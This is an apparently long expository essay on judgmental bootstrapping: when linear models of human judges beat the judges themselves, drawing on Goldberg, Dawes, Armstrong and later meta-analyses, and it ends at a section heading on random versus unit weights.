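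Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings removes much of the noise that a model would remove. Linear consistency rises to 0.89, so a model has little left to improve. Averaging also keeps any insight in the residuals that the clinicians share, which is probably why C is higher for the average than for the typical clinician. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them does. The drawback of pooling is that every clinician has to rate every patient.

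Consistency can also make judgments worse. Armstrong cites experiments showing that academic reviewers are biased against surprising new findings, and remarks that researchers with such findings should hope that reviewing is unreliable. A noisy reviewer sometimes accepts such a paper by accident, but a model of that reviewer would reject it every time. Across a set of cases, removing noise makes the ranking worse when G is negative, because the judge's policy then tends to rank cases in the wrong order.

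### Two causes of low linear consistency

If an officer's Rₛ is 0.8, the model accounts for 64% of the variance in her ratings, since 0.8² = 0.64. The other 36% could be noise, but it could also come from a rule she follows consistently that a weighted sum can't express, or from something in the files that the analyst never coded. Rₛ would be the same in all three cases.

Some of the literature blurs this distinction. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes Rₛ both as the reliability of judgments, meaning how dependably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information, and as the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. An officer who always follows the same complicated rule is perfectly reliable in the first sense, but her multiple correlation is below 1.

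Repeated judgments can separate the two. Suppose the officer rates the same files again after forgetting her first ratings. If her policy hasn't changed and the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of ratings equals the share of the variance that is stable. Subtracting Rₛ² gives the stable share that the linear model misses. An analyst with only one set of ratings from each of the three officers below couldn't tell them apart.

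| | Rₛ | Correlation between first and second ratings | Linear policy | Stable but missed by the model | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Officer B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Officer C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 64% | 36% | 0% |

The model of officer A discards only noise. Officer C's ratings contain no noise, so the model of her discards a pattern that she applies every time. Replacing her with the model could still improve accuracy if that pattern is unrelated to how students perform. Checking this requires data on student outcomes, because repeated ratings show only that the pattern is stable.

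Goldberg wrote that ten years of research had shown that, for many kinds of judge and decision, a linear equation predicts a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability. Officer B fits this description, since her reliability and the linear model's correlation with her ratings are both 0.80. Her reliability compares two sets of ratings that both contain noise. A perfect model of her policy would contain no noise, so it would correlate √0.80, or about 0.89, with her ratings. The linear model reaches only 0.80, so it has missed something stable in her policy.

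The model of Hoffman's judge of intelligence probably captured everything stable in his ratings. His Rₛ of 0.948 gives an Rₛ² of 0.90, which is above the 0.876 reliability of his ratings. If that reliability is the correlation between two sets of his ratings, the weighted sum accounts for all of their stable variation.

Experienced judges do seem to put valid information into their residuals. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth attribute the higher values to judges using information that the investigators hadn't included in their models.

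A linear model may lose little accuracy even when the correct rule is nonlinear. Dawes notes that researchers code each cue to have a monotonic relationship with the criterion, so the criterion consistently rises or consistently falls as the cue increases. A weighted sum can then approximate many nonlinear rules. Suppose two cues each run from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally common, and the true score is one cue multiplied by the other. The best weighted sum still correlates 0.95 with the true score.

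Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which this was enough to make the model more accurate than the person it modelled. Participants learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour according to a deliberately nonlinear rule. After training, one participant's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, while a linear model of those answers correlated 0.89. The participant had presumably learned some of the nonlinear rule, but applied it so inconsistently that the errors outweighed the benefit of knowing it.

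### The price of fitting the model

So far the model has been a perfect copy of the linear part of the officer's policy. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the weights from noisy ratings, and some of the noise ends up in the weights.

Suppose the officer's policy is a weighted sum of five cues and her noise has a variance of 1. The analyst fits six numbers (five weights and a constant) to 100 ratings. If the analyst fitted only a constant, the estimate would be the average of the ratings, and the noise in that average would have a variance of 1/100. Each additional weight adds 1/100 to the average squared error across the 100 cases.

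The reason is that each number the analyst can adjust gives the formula one more independent way to follow the noise. The squared noise in 100 ratings adds up to 100 on average. With six adjustable numbers, the formula absorbs 6 of that 100 and leaves the other 94 in the residuals. In general:

average estimation error = noise variance × number of coefficients / number of cases = 1 × 6/100 = 0.06

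The formula therefore replaces a noise variance of 1.00 with an average error of about 0.06. The error is slightly larger on new files because the weights were tuned to the old ones. The calculations in the last column below assume independent noise and normally distributed cues from the same population as before.

| Ratings used to fit five weights and a constant | Average error on those files | Average error on new files |
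|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With only 12 ratings, the model adds more error on new files than it removes. With 100 ratings, it achieves most of the available benefit, and 400 more would reduce the error by only about 0.05.

The officer's bias remains, and collecting more of her ratings wouldn't reduce it. Using several judges may not help either. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will give that information the wrong weight too.

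Estimation error is also why analysts keep the list of cues short. With 100 ratings, each extra cue adds estimation error equal to about 0.01 of the noise variance, so including it makes the model a better copy of the officer only if it explains more variance than that in her policy. This error grows when there are fewer ratings or the officer is noisier, so noisier judges, who most need a model, also have to provide more ratings.

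Armstrong recommends at least 20 cases if the analyst makes them up and more than 100 if they are real. He calls these rough estimates, based on published studies and conversations with researchers. Fewer invented cases are needed partly because the analyst can make the cues unrelated to one another. In real files, students with high grades often have high test scores too, which makes it hard to tell how much weight the officer gives to each. This uncertainty matters less when the model is used on similar files. If the model gives too much weight to grades and too little to test scores, the errors largely cancel for applicants whose grades and scores go together, but not for applicants with high grades and low scores.

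Goldberg's models had 12 coefficients, one for each of the 11 MMPI scales and a constant. He fitted them to smaller and smaller parts of the sample, then compared each clinician with the model of that clinician on the remaining patients.

| Patients used for fitting | Share of the 29 models that did better than their clinician on the remaining patients |
|---|---|
| 430 | 86% |
| 215 | 79% |
| 123 | 79% |
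| 86 | 72% |

He repeated this with the 200 patients from one setting, where the clinicians were most accurate. When he fitted the models to 66 patients, 97% did better than their clinicians, compared with 86% for 50 patients and 62% for 33. The last result is surprising because 33 patients is fewer than three per coefficient. The percentages don't show how much better the models were, and some of the differences were tiny.

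### Camerer's general conditions

Goldberg's equation gives the exact condition for a model to be more accurate than its judge, but checking it requires outcome data, which are usually missing where bootstrapping is most useful. An analyst can calculate Rₛ from the officer's ratings and the cues, but needs the students' results to calculate G, Rₑ and C.

Camerer (1981) tried to close this gap in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* by combining the mathematical condition with data from many studies and with what he considered psychologically plausible evidence about how its terms relate. He concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgments slightly under "almost any realistic task conditions", so an analyst could use it blindly when the criterion is missing or vague and still be confident of an improvement. Armstrong repeats the conclusion but leaves out "slightly".

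For a given officer, the condition depends on four things. First, a linear combination of the cues must predict the criterion reasonably well, so that Rₑ, which is a property of the task, is not too low. If Rₑ in the earlier example were 0.2 instead of 0.8, a C of just over 0.05 would be enough for the officer to outperform her model.

The remaining conditions concern the judge. Her policy must point in the right direction, so that G is clearly positive. She must depart from her own linear formula often enough for the model to improve on her by removing those departures, so that Rₛ is below 1. The departures must also contain little valid information, so that C is small. Without outcome data, the analyst can check Rₛ but must assume that G is positive and C is small for this judge, based only on what researchers found with other judges.

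How far those findings apply to professional decisions is debatable. Kaufmann and Wittmann criticize Camerer's review for including laboratory tasks, which may not resemble the decisions that professionals face. These tasks are a particular problem for C because many experimenters generate outcomes from a weighted sum of the cues plus random error, which leaves a judge nothing valid to add to that sum. A small C in such a task is therefore weak evidence about what an experienced officer might notice in a real file.

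Karelaia and Hogarth found that a model's advantage was larger when the criterion was more predictable, the judge less consistent and C smaller. Much of this follows from the equation, so it isn't independent evidence for Camerer's conclusion. Their more informative results are that the advantage was also larger when the experimenter supplied the cues, when the cues overlapped less, and when judges had less experience and no chance to learn.

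A model improves most on a judge when the task is predictable and the judge is inconsistent. In Karelaia and Hogarth's laboratory studies, the predictability of the task was unrelated to the consistency of the judges. In their field studies the two correlated at 0.52, so judges tended to be more consistent on more predictable tasks. The combination that most favours a model is therefore less common in real work than in the laboratory.

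The model's margin over the judge is also narrower when the judge is an expert. For tasks with expert judges, Karelaia and Hogarth's averages are 0.68 for G, 0.74 for Rₑ and 0.83 for Rₛ. These put the break-even C at roughly 0.23, compared with an average C of 0.17 for experts. An average expert would still do slightly worse than the model, but a somewhat better-informed one would not, and an analyst without outcome data can't tell which kind of expert provided the ratings.

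## How often models of judges have beaten the judges

In most published comparisons, a model of a judge predicts better than the judge, though often by a small margin. Armstrong found 11 studies that compared the two directly. By his count, the models were more accurate in eight, the judges in one, and two were ties. He calls the gains substantial, but the sizes in his table are his own verbal ratings, and the researchers measured their results in different ways. He rates a 6.4% cut in forecasting error as "large" and a rise in correlation from 0.84 to 0.89 as "small". His count also gives each study equal weight, although the number of test cases ranges from fewer than 20 to more than 26,000.

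### The early experiments

The rise from 0.84 to 0.89 comes from Yntema and Torgerson's 1961 experiment, and Armstrong gives both figures as averages for six participants. They judged the worth of 180 ellipses, which were worth more the larger, thinner and browner they were. Participants judged the whole set on each of 11 days and learned the correct worth after each judgment. On the twelfth day they judged the set again without feedback. Yntema and Torgerson also built models by asking the participants how much weight they gave to size, shape and colour, and these models averaged 0.89 too.

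Goldberg's models, when fitted to 123 patients, beat 79% of his 29 clinical psychologists, but typically by a small margin. His figures for the typical clinician across all 861 patients imply a correlation with the diagnosis of about 0.286 for the clinician and 0.313 for the model, a gain of less than 0.03.

Wiggins and Kohen reported a much larger gain in 1971. They asked 98 psychology graduate students to predict the first-year grades of 110 people entering graduate school, using ten cues. Every student was less accurate than the model built from that student's predictions. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the grades. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the models' gain at 0.17, so the models averaged about 0.50.

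Most of the models also did better than the combined forecast of all 98 students. Noise alone can't easily explain this, because averaging 98 forecasts should remove nearly all of it. The students may have shared a habit that a weighted sum could not reproduce and that did not improve their accuracy.

The 98 wins are not independent, because every student judged the same 110 people and anything unusual about those people affected every comparison. When Wiggins, Gregory and Diller repeated the study with 41 psychology students and 90 cases, the gain was only 0.06.

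Dawes's 1971 study of his own admissions committee at Oregon is closest to the admissions officer's case. He fitted a model to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants, with decisions ranging from "reject now" to "offer fellowship". The model's output correlated 0.78 with the decisions, and the committee admitted nobody whom the model placed in the bottom 55%. A department could have used the model to set aside more than half the applications without losing anyone the committee wanted.

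Accounts differ on how much more accurate the model was. Armstrong describes 19 accepted students who had been in the program for a year, and says the model's correlation with their success was roughly twice the committee's. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 111 judgments and a gain of 0.06. Doubling the committee's correlation would be a gain of 0.06 only if that correlation was about 0.06. The two accounts may refer to different groups of students.

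Neither figure is strong evidence. If the model's predictions correlate at 0.78 with the committee's ratings and neither predicts success well, chance alone can produce a gap between their correlations with success of about 0.30 among 19 students and 0.12 among 111. Dawes could also compare them only on students the committee had admitted. In the model's favour, the committee's rating was an average, usually of about five people's ratings, so averaging had already removed some of the noise.

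### Production managers

Studies of production decisions are useful because they measure the consequences for the business, such as the money a factory loses by always making too much. Correlation doesn't penalize a judge for always being too high. Bowman (1963) examined decisions about output and staffing at companies making ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. He fitted a regression to the managers' past decisions. In three of the four cases, following the formula would have worked better than what the managers actually did.

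Armstrong describes two later studies with similar results. Kunreuther (1969) built a two-variable model of production planning at an electronics firm, partly by questioning the managers and partly by regression. He estimated that the firm could have held 25% less inventory while improving its service. Moskowitz (1974) asked 86 managers to keep costs down in a simulated production problem, varying how far ahead they had to plan and how unreliable their sales forecasts were. The models made better decisions under every condition, and no manager did better than his or her own model.

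Bowman and Kunreuther estimated what would have happened if the companies had planned by formula, since neither did. Moskowitz compared managers with their models under the same conditions, but in a simulation where the models could use all the relevant information.

### When judges did as well or better

The largest study in Armstrong's review is also the only one in which the judges predicted better than their models. Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman (2000) studied 116 interviewers who assessed 26,197 men conscripted into the Israeli military. The interviewers rated each man's chance of success from 1 to 5, and the researchers modelled those ratings from six cues. The criterion was disciplinary trouble, such as desertion or imprisonment, over three years. The interviewers' ratings correlated 0.230 with the criterion, and the models' predictions correlated 0.216. The gap is tiny, but with so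 many men it is unlikely to be due to chance if the ratings and the models' predictions were even moderately correlated.

Armstrong argues that the models did worse than the interviewers because they consistently applied a wrong rule. The interviewers favoured independent men, and there is little reason to expect independence to keep a soldier out of trouble. This could explain why both correlations were low, but not why the interviewers did better, because they were following the same rule. The gain formula implies that a model that predicts in the right direction can do worse than its judge only if the judge's residuals contain valid information. The interviewers had met the men and probably noticed things that the six cues did not cover.

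Libby (1976) had 43 bank loan officers use five cues to predict which of 60 large industrial corporations would fail. Only ten of the 43 models (23%) predicted better than the officers they were based on. Goldberg reanalysed the data the same year and found that the cues were severely skewed, meaning that a few companies had extreme values. A weighted sum gives every extra point on a cue the same effect, so one extreme value produces an extreme prediction, whereas a loan officer may see such a company as only somewhat riskier than one with a less extreme value. After Goldberg transformed the cues to reduce the skew, 31 of the models (72%) beat their officers.

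Goldberg's correction is fair, because a bank could see the skew in its files without knowing which companies later failed. But he chose it after Libby had published the opposite result, and the gain was small, which Kaufmann and Wittmann put at 0.03. The officers' judgments also contained little noise for a model to remove. When Libby showed them ten of the companies a second time, some in the same sitting and some a week later, they gave the same answer 89% of the time.

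Roose and Doherty (1976) modelled 16 managers who predicted the success of life insurance agents. They started with 64 cues, used a statistical procedure to choose five, and tested the models on 160 other agents. Armstrong reports a small gain over the individual managers and rates it "negligible", but Kaufmann and Wittmann list a loss of 0.08. The largest losses in their data come from a 1963 study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from summaries of Rorschach inkblot tests. The models did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons, and worse than the students by 0.19.

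| Study | Judges | Cases used to fit / to test | Gain in correlation from using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yntema and Torgerson | 6 trained participants | 180, the same for both | 0.05 |
| Goldberg, psychiatric patients | 29 clinical psychologists | 123 / 738 | about 0.03, across all 861 |
| Wiggins and Kohen | 98 graduate students | 110, the same for both | 0.17 |
| Dawes | 1 committee | 384 / 19 | 0.06, on 111 judgments |
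| Libby, reanalysed by Goldberg | 43 loan officers | 60, the same for both | 0.03 |
| Roose and Doherty | 16 sales managers | 200 / 160 | −0.08, or a small gain |
| Ganzach and colleagues | 116 interviewers | 26,197 | −0.01 |

### Testing a model on the cases used to fit it

In five of Armstrong's 11 studies, the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same cases. This is less of a flaw than it would be for an actuarial model, which is fitted to outcomes. A model fitted to a judge's ratings can't pick up chance patterns in the outcomes, though it does pick up some of the judge's noise.

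The table applies the earlier calculation of estimation error to the five studies, with the same assumptions about noise and cues. It divides each error by the judge's noise variance, so a value above 1 means the model adds more error than it removes.

| Study | Coefficients | Ratings per judge | Error on the same cases | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yntema and Torgerson | 4 | 180 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
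| Wiggins and Kohen | 11 | 110 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Libby, reanalysed by Goldberg | 6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Advertising forecasts (Ashton, Ashton and Davis) | 6 | 42 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Loan defaults (Abdel-khalik and El-Sheshai) | 19, if all cues were in the model | 32 | 0.59 | 1.58 |

Testing the models on new cases would have made little difference in the first four studies. The problem is severe only in the study of loan defaults, where the models tied with 28 bank lending officers and might well have lost on a new set of loans.

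Some of the studies in the later meta-analyses have the same weakness. In three of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, people used 19 cues to predict which of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent. If the researchers put all 19 cues into the models, the error would be 0.50 on those patients and about 1.05 on new ones. Kaufmann and Wittmann list gains of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.01 for these studies, but a hospital that applied the models to its next 40 patients should expect lower gains.

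The study of advertising forecasts put the managers at a disadvantage. Thirteen managers predicted how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year, after seeing figures for the first one, two or three quarters. The models had smaller errors than 11 of the managers, tied with one and did worse than one, and their largest errors were 80% as large as the managers'. But the researchers showed the years out of order and did not say which year was which. A manager forecasting on the job would have known whether the economy was growing and how the previous year had gone. Hiding the dates did not affect the models, because they did not use them.

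Small samples of outcomes are a more general problem. Dougherty, Ebert and Callender (1986) modelled three experienced interviewers who had rated 120 taped job interviews, then tested the predictions against supervisors' ratings of the 57 people who were hired. The models predicted those ratings much better than two of the interviewers and about as well as the third, and Armstrong rates the gain as large. But the interviewers' predictions correlated only about 0.06 with the supervisors' ratings, and in a sample of 57, a correlation can easily differ from its true value by 0.2.

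### Average gains across many studies

The meta-analyses by Karelaia and Hogarth and by Kaufmann and Wittmann give a better idea of the size of the gain. Both use the lens model equation and count tasks rather than studies, so a study with four tasks counts four times. Karelaia and Hogarth's published version covers 249 task environments. In their 2007 working version, which covers 259 and has a detailed breakdown, the average correlation with the criterion was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges.

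Kaufmann and Wittmann covered 1,110 models across 52 tasks from 35 studies. They left out studies in which judges received feedback as they went along, reasoning that professionals rarely get it. This excluded Yntema and Torgerson's experiment and a large part of the other meta-analysis, in which 186 of the environments involved learning.

| Judges or setting | Average gain, Karelaia and Hogarth | Average gain, Kaufmann and Wittmann (95% interval) |
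|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.09 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |
| Some training | 0.05 | not separated |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.10) |
| Laboratory studies | 0.10 | not separated |
| Field studies | 0.06 | not separated |

Both meta-analyses find a clear gain for novices and very little for experts. Suppose the admissions officer's ratings correlate 0.49 with students' results, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. If scores are normally distributed and we pick two applicants at random, the one she rates higher will do better about 66 times in 100. Raising the correlation by 0.03 would make that 67. For a novice, a rise from 0.56 to 0.67 would take it from 69 to 73.

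The expert figure of 0.03 may even be slightly too high. It isn't at the midpoint of its interval, and weighting the listed task results by the number of judges gives about 0.02. The interval is also wider than it needs to be. Its width matches a calculation that treats each judge as a single observation of a correlation, but a judge and a model of that judge tend to be right and wrong about the same cases, so the difference between them varies much less than this calculation implies. If we instead treat each of the 32 expert tasks as one observation, with equal weight, the average gain is 0.015, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.04. We still can't rule out an average gain of zero for experts, but a gain of 0.10 looks very unlikely.

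Kaufmann and Wittmann say that the models did better than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks. But their table of results, to two decimal places, shows that the models did better in 35, did worse in 11 and tied in six. In the 32 expert tasks, the models did better in 19, did worse in eight and tied in five. A professional who used a model of her own judgments without checking it against outcomes would therefore have a reasonable chance of becoming slightly less accurate.

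Four of the zeros come from weather forecasters, whose predictions of temperature and rainfall were no worse than those of their models. Novices and experts did the same tasks in the weather study and in the 1963 study of Rorschach summaries. In the other studies they judged different things, so the gap between them could partly reflect the tasks. For instance, students estimated runners' marathon times, and models of the students gained between 0.16 and 0.24. Others judged an optical illusion or the motion of objects. Only 15 of the 270 models in the group that includes these tasks were of experts. Karelaia and Hogarth's data also come mostly from novices, who were the judges in 200 of the environments, compared with 27 for experts.

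One study inflates the average gain for novices. In 1978, Gorman, Clover and Doherty had eight students predict other people's scores on an attitude scale from interviews. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of 0.73 for the model over the students. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the students' predictions correlated 0.23 with the actual scores, which would put the model's correlation at an implausible 0.96. Camerer's earlier review gave a gain of 0.08. Leaving the study out would lower the average for novices from 0.12 to about 0.10, and the overall average from 0.07 to about 0.06.

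Including missing studies could move the average the other way. Kaufmann and Wittmann used a statistical method that checks whether the published results are lopsided and fills in the studies that would balance them. It added 12 tasks and raised the overall gain to 0.10. Measurement error can also make results look lopsided, so they advise caution about this estimate.

### When the criterion is someone's opinion

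The gain also depends on the kind of criterion. Kaufmann and Wittmann find an average gain of 0.08 for objective criteria, such as actual stock prices, and 0.07 for test scores. For subjective criteria, the average is 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. This group is the most relevant if the standard is a person's considered judgment, but it contains only four tasks.

| Judges | Task | Criterion | Gain |
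|---|---|---|---|
| 13 physicians | Severity of heart failure | One physician's judgment | 0.08 |
| 40 general practitioners | Whether to prescribe an antidepressant | An expert on the treatment guideline | −0.05 |
| 1 admissions committee (Dawes) | Whom to admit | Faculty ratings | 0.06 |
| 22 students | Which of two bags a series of chips came from | A hypothetical judge | 0.15 |

The chips task hardly belongs with the others, because its criterion was not a real person's opinion. Without it, the average weighted by the number of judges is about −0.02, mostly because of the 40 general practitioners. The researchers did not compare people's quick judgments with the same people's slower ones in any of these tasks. The data therefore provide very little evidence about whether a model would come closer than a judge's quick judgment to what the judge would conclude on reflection.

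### The corrected figure

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a corrected gain of 0.23, more than three times their main figure. The corrections, taken from the earlier meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues, adjust the correlations for the estimated loss from measurement error and from splitting a continuous quantity into two categories, such as success and failure.

Measurement error lowers correlations. If a school's record of student performance has a reliability of 0.64, any correlation with that record is √0.64, or 0.8, times the correlation with true performance. If a judge's predictions correlate 0.40 with the record and a model's correlate 0.47, their correlations with true performance would be 0.50 and about 0.59. The model's advantage grows from 0.07 to about 0.09 because both correlations are divided by 0.8.

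That kind of correction can't raise the gain from 0.07 to 0.23 on its own. The gain before correction was also 0.07 in the 44 tasks behind the corrected figure, so every correlation would have to more than triple. That would happen only if the outcome records had a reliability of about 0.09, which would make them nearly worthless. Most of the increase must come from correcting the parts of the lens model equation separately, in a way that raises the model's estimated accuracy more than the judge's.

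A user would not see most of this gain. An admissions office has to give the model the letters as someone scored them and fit it to the ratings the officer gave, so any part of the correction that removes error from the cues or the ratings describes a model that nobody could run. Correcting for errors in the criterion is easier to defend, because the model does rank students' true performance better than the records indicate, although the school would never see the difference in its own data.

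The table of corrected results probably has the labels for experts and novices swapped. As printed, it shows corrected gains of 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. It also gives uncorrected gains of 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, almost exactly the reverse of the main analysis. In the education tasks, 116 of the 156 judges were students, and the table gives gains of 0.15 for experts, 0.04 for novices and 0.12 overall. The overall gain can be 0.12 only if the 0.15 belongs to the students. With the labels exchanged, both the corrected and uncorrected results show novices gaining more.

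### Forecasting for a new population

Most of these studies are decades old. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment and deals with places where no outcome data exist. Its example is an ice-cream company that can predict sales at its New England shops and wants to open one in a distant country. An expert picks a New England shop that seems comparable and adjusts the existing model's prediction for that shop to fit the new location. After enough cases, the analyst fits a model to the expert's adjusted estimates.

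To test the idea, they recruited 1,440 people in the United States through an online work platform and registered their analyses in advance. Each participant predicted the average daily high temperature for every month of the year in one US city, one city elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. No participant received feedback. Half worked unaided, while the others first chose one of 18 large American metropolitan areas and saw its temperature curve as they made their forecasts.

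Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 forecasts for each city, producing 4,320 models. They compared the accuracy of the curves with that of the raw forecasts, using the average absolute error in degrees Fahrenheit.

Seeing the American curve reduced the average error from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees. Bootstrapping reduced it by a further 0.63 degrees for those participants, and by 0.75 degrees for those who had worked unaided, or about 5% in each case. The last column below is the reduction from both methods together minus the reduction from the American curve alone.

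| City to be predicted | Error unaided | Error with an American curve | Further change from bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0.1 worse |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9 | 12.5 | 0.7 better |
| In the southern hemisphere | 17.9 | 15.9 | 1.3 better |

The two methods helped in different places. An American curve predicts another American city well but Sydney poorly. Bootstrapping helped most where participants knew least, probably because their forecasts varied more from month to month, which left more noise to remove. This fits the larger gains for novices in the meta-analyses.

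For American cities, participants would have done better to copy the curve they had chosen than to adjust it. For cities in the southern hemisphere, adjusting made little difference on average, but it greatly reduced the errors of the tenth of participants who knew the most about climate. Some of them presumably knew to reverse the seasons, and a curve fitted to their forecasts preserves that correction.

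The models in this experiment were simpler than a model of an admissions officer, because the only cue was the month. Replacing each forecast with the average of the forecasts for the two adjacent months worked about as well as the fitted curve. The gain therefore came from temperatures changing gradually over a year, and a stack of applications has no obvious counterpart to that. Hardy and colleagues scored each curve on the same city and 12 months they had used to fit it. The ice-cream company would need a model that works for shops its expert has never considered, and the experiment did not test that.

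## Equal and random weights

A model of a judge applies the judge's weights consistently. To find out how much the weights contribute, we can replace them with arbitrary ones and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

In 1971, Dawes argued that bootstrapping works because the model extracts valid principles that the judge follows poorly. He then began to suspect that almost any linear formula would do better than a person, and in 1972 he asked a research assistant to draw weights at random. Dawes had already scored each cue so that a higher value should go with a higher criterion. For each cue, the assistant drew a number from a normal distribution centred on zero and dropped any minus sign. The assistant made 10,000 formulas this way for each data set. Dawes later wrote that his 1971 explanation was wrong.

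Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the work in 1974 as *Linear Models in Decision Making*. Hogarth reports in *On ignoring scientific evidence* (2006) that another journal had rejected the paper as "premature", and that distinguished members of a conference audience told Dawes the results were "impossible". The table gives the correlations with the criterion, as Dawes reported them in 1979.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
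|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades at Illinois, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades at Illinois, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Yntema and Torgerson's ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

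Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row. In 1972 Dawes said that random weights also did better on average than the models of the judges, but the models are ahead in two of the five rows. By 1979 he said only that the two performed about equally well. The models beat random weights most clearly on the ellipses, where participants had spent 11 days learning the correct answers, so their weights probably held some real information about those answers.

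Unit weights, which are equal weights on standardized cues, did better than the models of the judges in every row. Standardizing is essential. If a school added raw grade averages (3.0 to 4.0) to raw test scores (500 to 800), the grades would have almost no effect on the total.

There are only four sets of data here, because both groups of students predicted the same grades. The committee's 0.19 is also a rough figure. The committee's rating scale changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the figure.

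Unit weights must do better than the average random formula because averaging many random formulas gives equal weights. The average of several predictors correlates more highly with the criterion than the predictors do on average, as long as each correlates positively with the criterion and they don't correlate perfectly with one another. With very many predictors, the average's correlation with the criterion is the typical predictor's correlation divided by the square root of the average correlation among the predictors. The rise from 0.51 to 0.60 in the Illinois data implies that the random formulas correlated about 0.72 with one another, so they largely agreed about who would do well even though their weights had only their signs in common.

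### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose the best formula for predicting how applicants will do gives grades a weight of 3, test scores 2 and letters 1, all standardized. An analyst who doesn't know this gives each a weight of 1. The two scores are closely related:

3 × grades + 2 × test + 1 × letters = 2 × (grades + test + letters) + (grades − letters)

The best score is therefore twice the unit-weighted score plus a correction for applicants whose grades and letters disagree. If all three cues correlate 0.3 with one another, twice the unit-weighted score has a variance of 19.2 and the correction has a variance of 1.4. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the best score and the unit-weighted score is √(19.2/20.6), or about 0.97.

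When the cues correlate negatively, high values on one tend to cancel low values on another, so the shared part shrinks and the correction grows. The last column below shows the lowest correlation with the unit-weighted score that any set of weights with the right signs could produce, which occurs when only one cue has a nonzero weight.

| Correlation between each pair of cues | Variance of the shared part | Variance of the correction | Correlation between 3, 2, 1 and unit weights | Lowest possible correlation |
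|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26.4 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| −0.3 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| −0.45 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

If the best formula correlates 0.60 with students' results, unit weights would reach 0.58 when the cues correlate 0.3 and 0.48 when they correlate −0.3. These cases correspond to values of 0.97 and 0.81 for G, the term in the lens model equation for the match between a formula and the best one. Human judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's data had an average G of 0.81, so an analyst who knows only the signs of the weights can easily match the best formula better than a typical judge does.

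Getting a sign wrong does much more harm. With cues that correlate 0.3, subtracting the letters instead of adding them gives a score that correlates only 0.65 with the best one, even though letters are the least important cue. Subtracting grades rather than letters lowers the correlation to 0.26.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) offered a general proof that equal weights reduce accuracy only slightly. He assumed standardized, uncorrelated cues whose true regression coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, then replaced every coefficient with 0.5. He put the average loss at k/96 of the criterion's variance, where k is the number of cues. The figure should be k/48, because the average squared distance between 0.5 and a number spread evenly over that range is 1/48. For three cues, the loss is about 6% of the variance instead of 3%.

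That is a small share of the total variance, but it can be a large share of what the cues explain. Wainer noted that his result holds for any range of the same width. If the three coefficients lie between 0 and 0.5, the best formula explains 25% of the variance on average, and equal weights lose about a quarter of that. Wainer would discard cues with very small coefficients, which reduces the loss, but an analyst without outcome data can't tell which cues those are.

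Unit weights have another advantage, which is not part of the proof. Because the analyst doesn't estimate them from the data, they can't overfit, and a few extreme cases can't distort them. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than unit weights do. In the Illinois study, which had nine students per cue, unit weights predicted better than regression weights.

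Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 analysis also supported equal weights, but they would abandon equal weights if a large sample clearly showed that the true weights differed. Wainer thought that even then the loss would be too small to matter. Goldberg's data support Einhorn and Hogarth. With 861 patients and 11 cues, predictions from regression correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses and predictions from unit weights correlated 0.34, which is 21% of the variance against 12%. The regression weights contained a good deal of information, but the clinicians had not found it, since models of the clinicians had an average correlation of only 0.31.

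### Random weights against hiring experts

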